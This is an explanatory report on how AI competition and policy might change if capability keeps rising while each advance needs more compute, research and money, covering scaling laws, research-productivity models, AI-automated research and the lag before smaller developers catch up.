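# If AI keeps improving but becomes harder to develop: consequences for competition and policy

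## What the scenario says and what "harder to develop" means

Artificial intelligence could keep improving for years while each improvement takes more money, computer chips, electricity, data or research than the one before. The best systems of 2030 would then be well ahead of those of 2026, but the latest step would have taken far more resources than earlier steps of the same size. These growing demands could leave development to the few companies and countries that can meet them, or slow those leaders enough for others to catch up.

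Both halves of the scenario have some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, says that most experts expect AI to keep improving. It also estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and warns that developers may need ever-larger investments just to keep AI improving at its current rate.

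No single book or paper appears to set out the whole scenario, so a reader has to piece it together from works that each cover a part. Economists have written about the returns to computing power, lawyers about rules for large developers, and government foresight offices about futures in which AI progresses faster or slower.

### The basic terms

General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of the term and lists rival criteria, including capability relative to other models, capability combined with danger, and the amount of computation used in training. Some people dismiss the term as hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, sets no fixed threshold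 for computation, and treats the boundary as moving. That definition suits this report because developers trying to catch up must match models that keep improving. Laws often rely instead on a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

*Compute* is the computing work used to train or run a model. The word can also mean the chips that do this work. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

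A model consists largely of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In *pretraining*, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, the developer runs a very large amount of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Later stages refine the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics or programming.

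*Inference* means running a trained model, and *inference compute* is the compute used to run it, whether the model is serving users or generating material inside the developer's own training process. Inference compute has become more important since 2024, when developers began to scale up "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model can now give a better answer by using more inference compute, with no change to its weights.

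Developers have justified large training runs by *scaling laws*, which are measured relationships between a model's error and the compute, data and parameters used to train it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), stresses that these are trends in past data and guarantee nothing about the next run.

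*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Between 2012 and 2023, Hobbs and colleagues report, the compute that a fixed level of performance required fell by half roughly every eight months. At that pace, a result that takes eight units of compute today takes one unit in two years. Multiplying the two quantities gives *effective compute*:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

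If a developer doubles its compute and also finds a method that gets the same result with half as much, its effective compute quadruples. Rivals that learn the method also double their effective compute.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that others can run and modify it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it afterwards.

### Four kinds of difficulty

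In the strict sense, *rising difficulty* means that each further step in capability of the same size requires more inputs than the last. People who call AI "harder to develop" may mean this, or they may mean a shortage, an uncertain research problem or an obstacle to imitation. The kind of difficulty strongly affects which developers keep competing.

**Each step costs more.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute for a frontier training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. These figures don't by themselves show that an advance of a given size has become more expensive, because a run that costs ten times as much may deliver a larger advance. Testing this would require a common measure of advances, which is difficult to define because current systems excel at some hard tasks while failing at some easy ones.

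**A physical input runs short.** A developer with ample money may still lack chips, memory, electricity or suitable data. Hobbs and colleagues expect that if training runs keep growing at their present pace, limits on power will start to slow that growth around 2030. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own AI capability, notes that power and cooling infrastructure takes years to put in place. A bigger budget does little to shorten that wait, so the advantage goes to whoever already holds the grid connection or supply contract, even if others can bid more.

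**Progress depends on research whose results are hard to predict.** In late 2024, TIME described reports that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had failed to meet expectations in internal testing. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, told the magazine that every tenfold increase in scale requires different innovations. He did not conclude that progress would slow overall, and a different approach, training models to reason, soon produced further rapid gains. A bigger budget pays for more attempts to find such innovations, but it doesn't determine when one will succeed.

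**A finished advance is hard for others to copy.** *Sovereign by necessity?* gives the frontier laboratories' accumulated know-how as an example of something money alone does not buy. The value of that know-how is open to dispute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training compute, with only modest contributions from techniques specific to one developer. This finding deserves more weight than a general remark about expertise because it concerns measured performance, but the paper leaves reasoning systems to future research, and know-how could count for more there.

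These difficulties do not always increase together. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions. A frontier advance therefore does not always need a larger training run. The advance as a whole may still have been expensive, because most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development, and the compute count for the final run excludes experiments.

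An advance that is expensive to develop can still be cheap to copy. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to fine-tune highly capable ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because distillation relies on a stronger model, it cannot directly put a follower ahead of the leader.

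Conversely, a laboratory may find an inexpensive method and keep it secret. High cost protects a leader most when copying is also hard. If copying is easy, followers share the benefit of an advance the leader paid for.

### Slower growth, rising cost and the alternative scenarios

The level of AI capability can keep rising while its growth rate falls. If a measure of capability doubles in one year and then takes two years to double again, its growth has slowed sharply, but after those three years it is four times its starting level.

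The OECD working paper gives a fuller example in a scenario where progress slows. Each doubling in the length of task that AI systems can complete takes 30% longer. Task length means the time a human expert would need, for tasks that a system completes more than half the time. By mid-2030, the systems in this scenario can handle two-day software tasks, and Hobbs and colleagues describe them as markedly more capable than those of 2025. In the scenario where progress stalls, systems can handle four-hour software tasks.

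That lower figure is already out of date. METR, which evaluates AI models, put the figure at about 12 hours for February 2026, at a success rate of around 50%, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The OECD analysis used information up to October 2025. A stall remains possible, but for software it would now begin from a higher level.

Rising difficulty is separate from both the level of capability and the rate of improvement. If each step needs twice the inputs of the last, a developer can keep a steady pace by doubling its inputs each time. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A steady rate of improvement does not prove that progress remains easy, because developers may be offsetting rising difficulty with larger budgets. The scenario covers both a steady pace and a slower one, as long as capability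 keeps rising.

| Scenario | Capability by 2030 | Inputs for a further step of the same size | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues but gets harder | Well above the present level | Rising | Returns to compute diminish or inputs grow scarce, while spending continues |
| Progress stalls | Close to the present level | Beyond what developers can or will supply | Current methods reach their limits, or investment collapses |
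| Progress stays easy | Well above the present level | Flat or falling | Better methods offset the greater difficulty of the remaining problems |
| AI research accelerates itself | At or above human level in most cognitive tasks | Falling, at least for a time | AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI |

Published scenarios divide the future somewhat differently. Hobbs and colleagues sort theirs by whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Either slowing or continuing progress could involve rising difficulty. They compare slowing progress to the discovery of antibiotics, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once researchers had exhausted the easier finds. They compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots.

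None of the four rows is a forecast, because none gives an outcome a probability that people can later judge against events. In one pilot study, forecasters did estimate a probability: the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters.

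A scenario describes what would follow if a given outcome came about. The Government Office for Science recommends scenarios for deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data or calculation will not settle the matter. Officials can use them to check whether a policy, such as a rule that applies only above a compute threshold, would still work if progress stalled or if small developers caught up. Neither the Office nor the OECD assigns probabilities to its scenarios, and the Office expects the real future to mix elements of several. Evidence that development is getting harder has to come from measurements of inputs and results, not from a scenario, however plausible.

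### Shut out or caught up

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) states that high development costs favour concentration, and that ties between chip suppliers, cloud companies, model developers and the products that reach users reinforce it. A new firm may build a good application and still depend on a few incumbents for the chips, cloud services and models it needs. The Government Office for Science also expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, but expects many capabilities behind the frontier to become widely available commodities.

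Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, draw the opposite conclusion from diminishing returns. They model systems that learn to predict the next fragment of text, and find that each additional unit of compute adds less capability. A company could therefore expand its compute exponentially faster than its rivals and eventually have little advantage in capability. In their account, poorer developers can approach the leaders because further progress is difficult.

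*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) expects frontier models and their competitors to converge only on certain measures of capability, and allows that frontier models may pull ahead in the short term even where they eventually converge. If that lead lasts long enough, it could matter more than the eventual convergence. The research organisation RAND has modelled how a leader might turn better AI and wider deployment into further investment until its rivals can no longer catch up. Under other conditions in the same model, competitors move back towards balance.

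"Catching up" can mean narrowing the *capability gap*, which is the difference in performance between leader and follower at one date, or shortening the *time lag*, which is how long the follower takes to reach a level that the leader has already reached. Suppose the leader's score on some test rises by ten points a year and the follower is exactly one year behind, so the gap is ten points. If the leader slows to four points a year and the follower stays one year behind, the gap eventually shrinks to four points, even though the lag has not changed.

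Governments may care about either quantity. A state that wants a particular service from AI can wait, because a fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap, as *Sovereign by necessity?* observes. A state that fears an adversary's newest system gains less from cheap access to last year's level. To keep pace, it must reinvest amounts that compound each year.

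## Theory of how progress can continue while each step costs more

The theory relies mainly on the scaling law and an equation that links gains in algorithmic efficiency to the research effort that produces them.

### Equal steps cost equal multiples

A scaling law usually splits a model's error into a floor, which no amount of compute removes, and a reducible part above it. As the developer adds compute, C, the reducible part shrinks:

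reducible error = constant × C<sup>−a</sup>

The exponent a measures how quickly reducible error falls as compute grows. To halve that error, a developer has to multiply its compute by 2<sup>1/a</sup>. Small differences in a greatly change this multiple. With illustrative values, it is about 100 if a is 0.15 and about a million if a is 0.05.

| Reducible error, compared with the start | Compute needed if a = 0.15 | Compute needed if a = 0.05 |
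|---|---|---|
| One half | About 100 times | About 1 million times |
| One quarter | About 10,000 times | About 1 trillion times |
| One eighth | About 1 million times | About 1 million trillion times |

Each halving multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so each requires a larger increase than the last. Suppose a smaller step takes ten times the compute and the current training run costs $500 million. If chip prices and algorithms don't change, the next run costs $5 billion and the one after it $50 billion. The cost rises tenfold with each step even though the scaling law holds exactly, so a developer can't conclude from such increases that the law is breaking down.

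If the multiples themselves grew, so that the first step took ten times the compute, the next 20 times and the third 40 times, three steps would take 8,000 times the original compute instead of 1,000 times. This could happen if *a* fell as models got larger, or if good data ran short. People call both cases "diminishing returns", but a developer facing constant multiples can keep a steady pace by expanding compute at a steady percentage rate, while one facing growing multiples has to keep raising that rate.

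The available evidence suggests that each equal gain in AI capability requires multiplying training compute by about the same factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Across many orders of magnitude, the score has risen by nearly the same number of points each time developers multiplied compute by a given amount. The paper's estimate of the slope, taken from Epoch AI's data, implies that one extra point requires about 17% more compute and ten points require nearly five times as much. However, developers have published little about the scaling of reinforcement learning, the later, reward-based stage of training, although it has become more important. Estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are also uncertain.

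Developers have been able to achieve these multiples because effective compute has grown in multiples too. CFG, a European think tank, estimates that more compute and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year. At 15 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 20 months and a millionfold increase about five years. If growth slowed to four times a year, the hundredfold increase would take more than three years. Capability would keep rising along the same curve but reach each level later.

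### How research turns into efficiency

Part of this growth comes from better algorithms, which someone has to discover. Cunningham and colleagues describe that work with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is algorithmic efficiency and S is research input, a simple version is:

growth rate of A = k × S<sup>m</sup> × A<sup>−b</sup>

Research input includes staff, the compute they use for experiments and any AI systems that do research. The exponent m measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress. It is below one if, for example, teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder the next proportional gain becomes as efficiency rises, and k is a constant.

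Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if the two changing terms cancel out. The boost from additional research, m times the growth rate of S, must equal the drag from rising difficulty, b times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, the steady state is:

growth rate of A = (m/b) × growth rate of S

If m/b is 1, tripling efficiency every year requires tripling research input every year. After five years the developer would need 243 times its original research input to keep the same pace. The cost would rise by less than that if chips got cheaper, although researchers' wages are unlikely to fall.

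Suppose instead that research input grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Efficiency growth then slows towards the same rate. With m and b both equal to 1, it falls from a factor of 3 a year to about 2 after one year and about 1.6 after five. With m and b both equal to 0.5, their ratio is unchanged, so efficiency growth slows towards the same rate but takes twice as long. Efficiency could therefore keep growing quickly for several years after growth in research input has slowed.

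In this model, progress continues even if research input stays constant. With m and b at 1, constant input raises efficiency by the same absolute amount each year, to about 6.5 times its starting level after five years. If efficiency had kept tripling every year, it would have reached 243 times that level.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate m/b for AI by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. Their figures are a tripling of efficiency each year and about threefold growth in both the number of researchers and experimental compute, which gives a ratio of 1. The method assumes that efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. If developers have expanded research faster than a steady state required, the ratio understates what research can achieve.

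### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence for a positive b comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined industries, products and firms. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or of productivity, divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay alone wouldn't look like a larger effort.

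Bloom and colleagues' leading example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Chipmakers kept the doubling going, but by the time of the study it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same combination of rising effort and falling research productivity in every area they studied.

One criticism of the Moore's law estimate concerns which companies' research it counted. The blog Nintil found that Intel dominated the spending in the data, and that some of the other companies had little to do with fitting more transistors onto a chip. AMD had recently improved its processors much more cheaply than Intel, so the measured decline in research productivity may have reflected Intel becoming less efficient. Nintil therefore repeated the calculation with only the manufacturer TSMC and the companies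 that supply chipmaking equipment. Research productivity still declined, as these companies' research effort, adjusted for wages, grew about eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

Nintil's figures also allow a rough comparison with AI. Over those 20 years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 400-fold at the pace of Moore's law. An eightfold increase in research for a 400-fold gain implies an m/b of nearly 3, against 1 in the estimate for AI. On these numbers, AI developers have had to expand research much faster than chipmakers for the same proportional gain. But the AI figure covers only a few years of very rapid hiring, so it could change a lot.

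A deeper objection is to how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity. They treat it as constant only when a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. A short commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series asked why that should be the benchmark. Nintil raises the same doubt and suggests that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs may be how research has always worked. On that view, nothing has gone wrong with science, and the finding that ideas are getting harder to find is partly a result of measuring progress in percentages.

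This complaint is fair for the economy as a whole but weaker for AI. If capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, efficiency gains should be measured in percentages. Raising efficiency from 100 to 200 then improves capability about as much as raising it from 1 to 2. A research team that added the same absolute amount of efficiency each year would improve capability by less each year.

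Other economists dispute the finding itself. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Teresa Fort and four co-authors, tracks US firms' patents over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. Fort and her co-authors conclude that growth has become harder to achieve even though ideas have not become harder to find. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since one may cover a breakthrough and another a detail, but the steady link to productivity makes it harder to dismiss the extra patents as trivial.

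*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports that the returns to research rose sharply. It attributes the disappointing growth in overall productivity to faster obsolescence and more intense technological rivalry. AI developers may likewise have to spend more each year because competitors overtake their advances sooner, even if new ideas are no harder to find.

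The dispute affects how much AI could contribute by doing research. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy is to add more researchers, which AI could supply in huge numbers. If something other than ideas holds growth back, more researchers would help less. For AI development itself, the model of rising difficulty still looks like the better starting point. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also find progress slowing unless research input grows, and those studies bear more directly on AI development than patent counts do.

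Progress per year need not slow as each step becomes harder. People can work in parallel, and shared methods and results save them from repeating earlier work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples, and points out that progress speeds up when such gains outweigh the extra effort each step needs. The online post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* goes further and describes the slower growth of the past 50 years as a historical exception, because over the long run people's ability to find ideas has generally grown faster than the difficulty of finding them.

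### AI as a researcher

AI could tip this balance by doing some of the research itself. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to the research effort that produces better algorithms. Suppose people and chips stay fixed and research input grows as A<sup>f</sup>, where f measures the strength of this feedback. The earlier formula becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A<sup>mf − b</sup>

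As efficiency improves, the growth rate rises if m × f is greater than b, falls if m × f is smaller, and stays constant only if the two are exactly equal. If m and b are both 1, a feedback of 0.5 halves the growth rate each time efficiency quadruples. With a feedback of 1.2, the growth rate rises by almost 60% with every tenfold gain in efficiency.

Automating research can therefore produce runaway progress only if AI adds research capacity faster than the difficulty grows. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that this explosion may not happen, because each new generation of machines also faces a harder problem.

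Feedback that is too weak to sustain growth by itself can still make efficiency grow much faster. If people and chips also keep increasing, the steady growth rate of efficiency is m/(b − mf) times the growth rate of those outside inputs. For example, if m and b are 1, f is 0.5, and outside inputs grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, compared with 1.5 without the feedback. Each addition of people and chips achieves more, but the developer still needs to keep adding them to maintain the pace, so the scenario of rising difficulty holds.

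### Why the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three measurable quantities: the return to research (m/b), how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. Progress sustains itself if the product of all three exceeds 1. The product of the last two corresponds to f.

They set the return to research at 1, as described above. For the response of capability to algorithms they use 6.5, the slope of the Epoch index, assuming that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way. They had almost no direct evidence on how research responds to more capable AI, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be. Given the other two values, each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% (1/6.5) more effective. For example, Anthropic's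 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

To see how far reality was from this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures how much AI helps people with their own tasks, and labour is only one input to research.

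The conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging how close AI is to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if AI had only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point and the loop would fall short of both thresholds.

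The estimate also averages over a period in which the feedback was probably getting stronger, so a recent model may add more per point than the average since early 2025 suggests. Developers' rapidly growing use of AI in research affects the estimate in opposing ways. If research input has grown faster than threefold a year, each unit returns less than assumed, but research that relies more on AI also gains more when AI improves. In a July note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

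Experiments on one small problem suggest how the feedback could weaken. Volunteers compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. With 82 improvements, they made the training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder's report on work by METR. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed now takes people about 16 hours and costs around $2,500. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the same task, with budgets of up to $10,000 each.

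Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human work declined less. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the fruit within its reach. Once only the high branches are left, spending more on the robot achieves little. A more capable agent may reach higher, so the result is better evidence about running today's agents for longer than about what their successors could do. The starting point was also already highly optimised, which left few easy gains for anyone.

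Research on larger models has other possible bottlenecks. AI agents might generate thousands of ideas and then wait for the chips needed to test them. They might also run experiments well but lack the judgement to choose good ones, in which case human researchers would be the limit. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experimental compute, but their results are inconclusive. This matters for f because if labour can't replace compute, more AI labour adds little once the chips are fully occupied.

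### What would end the scenario

Developers could maintain the pace of progress without adding staff and chips if m × f rose above b and stayed there. Each step might still take more research work than the last, but AI would supply the extra work. Developers could observe this directly, because efficiency growth would speed up while staff and chips stayed flat. Faster progress during a spending boom would not be enough to show it.

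A brief period above the threshold would not end the scenario either. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them almost free. Overall efficiency doubles, but the other part then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think acceleration could be confined to tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as optimising code. AI would then get much better at parts of AI research but improve more slowly at the less orderly work that most of the economy depends on.

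Progress could also become easy without AI systems helping with the research. A new training method might raise the exponent a, so that each step took a smaller multiple of compute, or make possible a new set of improvements for which b was close to zero. A discovery would end the scenario only if it changed how costs grow from one step to the next, because a one-off gain would only delay the higher costs.

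Progress could instead stall if investment collapsed, current methods reached a limit, or better algorithms stopped working without more compute. Slower growth in inputs would not be enough in these formulas, since even constant research continues to produce some gains. There is some evidence that better algorithms depend on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic advances had helped large training runs much more than small ones.

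In an extreme version of this pattern, new algorithms are useless until the developer has enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop improving too, however many ideas AI researchers produced. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips became the lasting constraint, developers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues think such methods might still make rapid self-improvement possible.

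## Theory of who gains when development gets harder

The formulas so far describe the costs of a single developer. Competition complicates the analysis because rivals usually get cheaper chips and better algorithms too, and some can copy a finished model without paying for the research behind it. Some published arguments conclude that the largest spenders stay ahead, others that followers end up close behind them, and others that the result depends on whether the money is spent on training models or running them.

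### Why cheaper training can leave the leader ahead

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper very quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that correctly labels 93% of a standard set of photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year. It fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

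Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of such progress. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance over time. A university may now be able to match last year's best model, but the company that built that model can use the same savings to train a better one.

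The model includes companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very small ones. A new capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The heaviest spenders reach that level first. The others follow as costs fall, but by then the heaviest spenders have advanced further, so capabilities spread while the order of developers stays the same.

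A lead is worth most when a small improvement makes a model useful for something new. Until others reach that level, the leader may face little competition or even hold a monopoly. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller companies to respond by specialising. By 2023, several had built models well below OpenAI's GPT-4 in general ability but better at finance or coding assistance.

### How long a follower waits

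Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is roughly the pattern in the Epoch index. A leader spends R times as much as a follower. Both have the same chips and algorithms, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year for both of them. The follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up the factor R, so g<sup>lag</sup> = R, or:

time lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

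Here ln is the natural logarithm. CFG's estimate of current growth in effective compute starts at 12 times a year, and a factor of 3 represents a severe slowdown.

| Leader's spending compared with the follower's | Time lag if g = 12 | Time lag if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | About 11 months | About 2.1 years |
| 100 times | About 1.9 years | About 4.2 years |

The capability gap follows a different formula:

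capability gap = k × ln(R)

The constant k is the number of points capability gains per unit of ln(compute). If k is 6.5, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use for the Epoch index, a tenfold spending advantage gives a lead of about 15 points and a hundredfold advantage about 30. The formula doesn't include g, so these leads are the same however fast the field is moving. When g is 12, the leader gains about 16 points a year, so a 15-point lead represents 11 months of progress. When g is 3, the leader gains about 7 points a year, and the same lead represents two years.

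A slowdown alone therefore doesn't help a follower that trains its own models. The follower is just as far behind on any given date and has to wait longer to reach each level of capability. If g fell from 12 to 3, it would have to raise its spending from a twelfth of the leader's to a third to keep a one-year lag. Rising difficulty can help followers only by changing the spending ratio, making copying more useful, or limiting how much better a model can get.

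### Unequal spending and unequal algorithms

Pilz and colleagues begin with three simplifying assumptions: each developer's spending stays constant, all developers share improvements in efficiency, and each can use only the models it trains itself. The lag formula relaxes the first assumption slightly, allowing budgets to grow as long as they grow in proportion. As they acknowledge, none of the three assumptions holds in practice.

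Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others. The compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year chips give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, and the leading developers multiply their spending by about 3.6. Under these assumptions, a leader's effective compute grows 14-fold each year, compared with 3.9-fold for a developer with a fixed budget.

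If the two developers start level, the one with the fixed budget falls about half a year further behind each year, or about eight points on the Epoch scale. Rising costs could help followers most in this case, because a leader whose revenue no longer covers the next budget increase has to stop widening the ratio between its budget and theirs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* therefore singles out revenue as the measure to watch.

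Secret algorithms add to the leader's advantage. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4. If a leader spends ten times as much as a follower and also gets three times as much from each unit of compute, the ratio in the formula becomes 30. At g = 12, the lag rises from 11 months to 16. Secrecy probably helps leaders less than spending does. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 14–18% of performance differences between language models to effects specific to one company, and 80–90% of the differences at the frontier to training compute.

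Even a published algorithm can favour the larger developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains in language models, at the scale of 2023, to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The exact share depends on extrapolating from experiments, but the larger gains for large runs are hard to reconcile with any theory in which everyone benefits equally.

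*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) plots capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. An algorithm that raises the whole line gives every developer the same number of extra points, while one that makes the line steeper gives more to those with more compute. In the formula for the gap, a steeper line means a larger k, so the gap widens even if the spending ratio stays the same. The paper's main estimates assume that algorithms raise the line without making it steeper. Testing the alternative would require comparing models at very different scales, which the paper leaves to future work.

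### What copying changes

A follower that can copy doesn't have to make up the factor R. It can distil the leader's model, download published weights or, if it is a determined state or criminal group, steal unpublished ones. Its lag then depends mainly on how long copying takes.

Suppose a follower can reproduce each advance six months after it appears, however much the leader spent on it. Because the lag is fixed, the capability gap shrinks when the leader slows down. It falls from about 8 points on the Epoch scale when g is 12 to less than 4 when g is 3.

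| If progress slows | Time lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| The follower trains its own models, with a fixed spending ratio | Lengthens | Stays the same |
| The follower copies after a fixed delay | Stays the same | Shrinks |

Much of the disagreement over who gains from a slowdown is about which row describes real followers, many of which do some of each. A leader can also move a rival from one row to the other by restricting access to its best models or keeping them for internal use. A follower that had relied on copying would then need its own research skills and chips, and the spending ratio would matter again.

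### When performance reaches a ceiling

Leaders can also lose their advantage when better performance brings no further benefit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly worth paying for. In other cases, the application limits how much performance is useful. One that responds to a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. In such cases, Pilz and colleagues expect the performance effect to fade while the access effect continues, allowing smaller developers to catch up gradually.

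Gundlach and colleagues extend this reasoning to language models in general. They measure performance by prediction error, which cannot fall below a certain floor, and compare a leader whose budget grows 3.6-fold a year with a developer whose budget stays fixed. With their figures, the difference in reducible error (the part above that floor) peaks after a little over three years, at about 24% of the error both had at the start. It falls to about 10% after ten years and about 1% after twenty.

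As a ratio, however, the gap in these figures grows. The smaller developer's model has seven times the leader's reducible error after ten years and about fifty times after twenty. Someone who asks a single question may never notice the difference. But in a thousand-step job that one mistake would ruin, a model that errs once in 10,000 steps will usually succeed, while one that errs seven times as often will fail about half the time.

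*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares authors with the earlier paper, turns this into a general rule. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, the leader and the fixed-budget developer eventually converge on it. If it has no limit, they converge only if it grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). For example, the same two models can converge on the percentage of questions they answer correctly, which can't exceed 100, and keep moving apart on the length of task they can complete, which has no limit.

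Chess shows why the choice of measure matters. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, so expensive computers have no advantage against humans. But when two chess programs play each other, the stronger one still tends to win. Pilz and colleagues expect a small lead to remain valuable in financial trading, litigation and other fields where people pay to beat an opponent. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into office software they already use.

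### The spread of dangerous capabilities

The access effect applies to harmful capabilities as well as useful ones. A developer with a very large budget will probably be the first to build a model that can find flaws in software or help design a biological weapon. Others will later be able to train an equivalent, even if the first developer never shares its model. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time in between the "critical period" and urge governments to use it to prepare defences.

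The lag formula gives a rough estimate of this delay. Suppose a group has a fixed budget of one hundredth of what the leader spent on the dangerous model. If the cost of a given capability falls 3.9-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the group can afford an equivalent in about 3.4 years. If the cost only halves each year, it takes about 6.6 years. Slower progress in chips and algorithms therefore lengthens the delay, provided nobody steals the weights or publishes similar ones.

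How useful that time is depends on the threat. A developer with a stronger model could find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biology, the attacker may have the easier task, since even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* adds that some harms depend on crossing a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once many groups have crossed it, the leader's better model offers little protection.

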